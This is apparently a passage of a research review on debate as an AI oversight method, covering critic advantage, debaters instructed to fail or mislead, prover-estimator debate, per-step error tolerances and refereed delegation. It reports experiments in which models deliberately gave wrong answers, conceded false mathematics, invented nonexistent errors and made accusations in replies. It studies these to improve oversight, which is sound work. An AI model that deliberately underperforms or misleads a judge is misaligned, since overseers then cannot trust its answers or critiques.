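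Bob has an advantage even when Alice makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that he reads her solution before he writes his critique, so she has to prepare for any attack he might choose. In early trials with no word limit on his critiques, Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A limit restrains him, but it may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's opening solution.

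### Mistakes made on purpose

The closest thing to an experiment with planted errors comes from the same study, in which Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she obeyed, making careless omissions and leaps of logic, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training on the debate rewards overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as an Alice trained without the instruction.

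In another run with the weakened judge, they also told Bob to mislead. At first he missed blatant errors and conceded to plainly wrong mathematics, and later he claimed to find errors that weren't there. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. This is some evidence for the view that training needs only a good average, since Alice became more accurate even though Bob was often wrong.

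These were instructions to fail, so they didn't directly test the effect of occasional mistakes in an otherwise honest argument. A direct test would introduce errors into a known share of the subclaims in correct arguments and measure how often a trained challenger finds the errors and wins. It would also need to compare errors that affect the conclusion with errors that don't.

The training runs also bear on the worry that honest debaters will forget how to refute lies. Kenton and colleagues played each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the opponent. They saw no clear cycles, and both players seemed to stop improving at about the same stage as Alice's accuracy levelled off. However, about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak, so Bob always had errors to practise on, and a prover that was almost always right would be a harder test.

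### Whether a reply can rescue a debater

In the two-state model, a debater can recover from a mistake in later rounds, but the experiments give mixed evidence on whether extra rounds help.

Kenton and colleagues added a round in which Alice answered Bob's critique. Her reply made no difference with their usual judge but helped a lot with the weakened judge, bringing her accuracy close to what she reached with the usual judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply improved the proposer's accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

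A reply seems most useful when the judge can't check the critique without help. But none of these studies shows whether replies exposed false objections or corrected real mistakes. The difference matters for an honest prover, who only has to repeat the truth to answer a false objection but has to admit or defend a real mistake. In the weakened-judge runs, Alice's replies turned to capital letters and accusations against Bob.

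Arcadia Alignment also tested whether a more persistent critic does more harm. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. It then compared an ordinary critique with the one out of ten that most lowered the judge's opinion of the proposer. If correct solutions had contained many mistakes that only a persistent critic could exploit, the stronger critiques should have pushed the proposer away from those solutions. The stronger critiques made no clear difference to the accuracy of the winning solutions, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

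### Prover-estimator debate with small models

None of the other debates between models described so far used a tree of subclaims. Guan and Hou trained debaters to split claims, but their experiment, mentioned earlier, failed to produce truthful reasoning. Their prover and estimator debated reading-comprehension questions, and larger commercial models judged whether the last subclaim was true. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, as recommended in the theory.

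The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, barely better than guessing. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could access the whole passage. The prover hardly changed during training. A model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern over 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

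The prover's splits were even worse than the estimator's guesses. In the sample debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. If a subclaim is unrelated to the claim above it, the judge's answer to the final subclaim gives no information about the original claim, and neither player can learn from it.

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes a prover that can answer every subclaim. The models in this experiment fell so far short of this that the results can't show how sharply the protocol gets worse when a prover falls only slightly short. The experiment also didn't separate the debaters' errors from those of the models that judged the last subclaim, whose verdicts Guan and Hou describe as noisy. Guan and Hou propose testing splits, probabilities and final verdicts one at a time before training everything together,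 which would separate these errors.

### From whole answers to single steps

The error rates in these studies are for whole answers, while the tolerances worked out earlier are for single subclaims. A rough conversion is possible if an answer depends on a known number of equally difficult steps with independent errors. Twenty steps is an illustrative assumption.

| Measured error | Per whole answer | Per step, with 20 steps |
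|---|---|---|
| Best checking rate in Elasky and colleagues' study | 9% | 0.47% |
| Worst checking rate in the same study | 24% | 1.4% |
| Trained Alice's final answers | 25% | 1.4% |

For comparison, the randomised debate with ρ at 4 and three levels is guaranteed to favour honesty only if the slip rate is below 0.52%. The best checker would barely meet that limit, and the other two would not. None would come near the 0.004% needed for six levels. If the answers depended on 100 steps instead of 20, the checkers' slip rates would be between 0.09% and 0.3%, so all three would qualify for three levels but still none for six.

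The conversion could be wrong in either direction. Many failures on hard problems happen because the model doesn't know how to solve the problem, not because it slips, so the true slip rate is lower than the table suggests. On the other hand, real steps aren't independent. A model that writes down a wrong intermediate result will usually build on it, just as Alice has to invent a prime to support her earlier miscount. One slip can then make many later subclaims wrong, which gives an opponent more places to find it.

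Having several copies of a model vote on each step could reduce the error rate. If three copies each get 1.4% of steps wrong independently, the majority is wrong on only about 0.06%. But if 40% of a model's errors are misconceptions that every copy shares, in line with the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured between two copies of a small model, the majority gets about 0.6% of steps wrong. That is slightly too many for the shallow debate, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.56%.

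### When two honest computers disagree

*Refereed delegation*, a method developed by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, settles similar disputes between computers. A client with little computing power gives two computers the same long calculation and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the computers compare the states of their calculations at the halfway point. If those states match, the computers diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step that both began in the same state but finished in different ones. The client carries out that step itself to see which computer is wrong.

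The client gets the right result as long as at least one computer is honest. In this recursive debate, the honest side can't attack the wrong subclaim, because it finds the error by comparing its record with its opponent's. Honest AI debaters have no complete record of correct steps to compare, so they have to judge where the error is at each split.

The method can still rule against an honest computer, because it assumes that every step has one right result. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics chips divide long sums among many small processors, and different chips may combine the parts in different orders. Two honest computers that run the same neural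 network can therefore get results that differ in the last digits. The halving procedure would find the first step where their results differ, and the client's own calculation of that step could match at most one of the two results.

Verde, a 2025 system that applies refereed delegation to machine learning, fixes the order of the arithmetic so that honest computers with different hardware get exactly the same digits. Any remaining difference indicates a fault or a lie. The nearest equivalent in debate is a proof written in Lean.

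Tolerance-aware verification accepts small differences between results without changing the arithmetic. It sets a range for each operation within which honest results should fall, and a computer loses only if its result is outside that range. Designers can calculate the range from the largest rounding error the arithmetic allows, or measure how much results differ between real chips. A measured range is usually narrower, which makes cheating harder but may exclude an unusual honest result. If each range covers 99.9% of honest results and a calculation has 1,000 operations, an honest computer has a 63% chance of falling outside at least one range, assuming the operations are independent. An opponent who can search the whole record would find that operation, just as an observant challenger finds the one bad step in a written argument.

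A wider range protects the honest computer but lets a cheat add a small error to every operation, much as the prover in Holland and colleagues' analysis can slant each of her estimates. Designers can limit this because they know before the calculation starts how large a rounding error can be. An honest debater's mistakes have no such limit. Misreading a paper may change a conclusion slightly or reverse it, and nobody knows which until someone works out how the conclusion depends on that paper.
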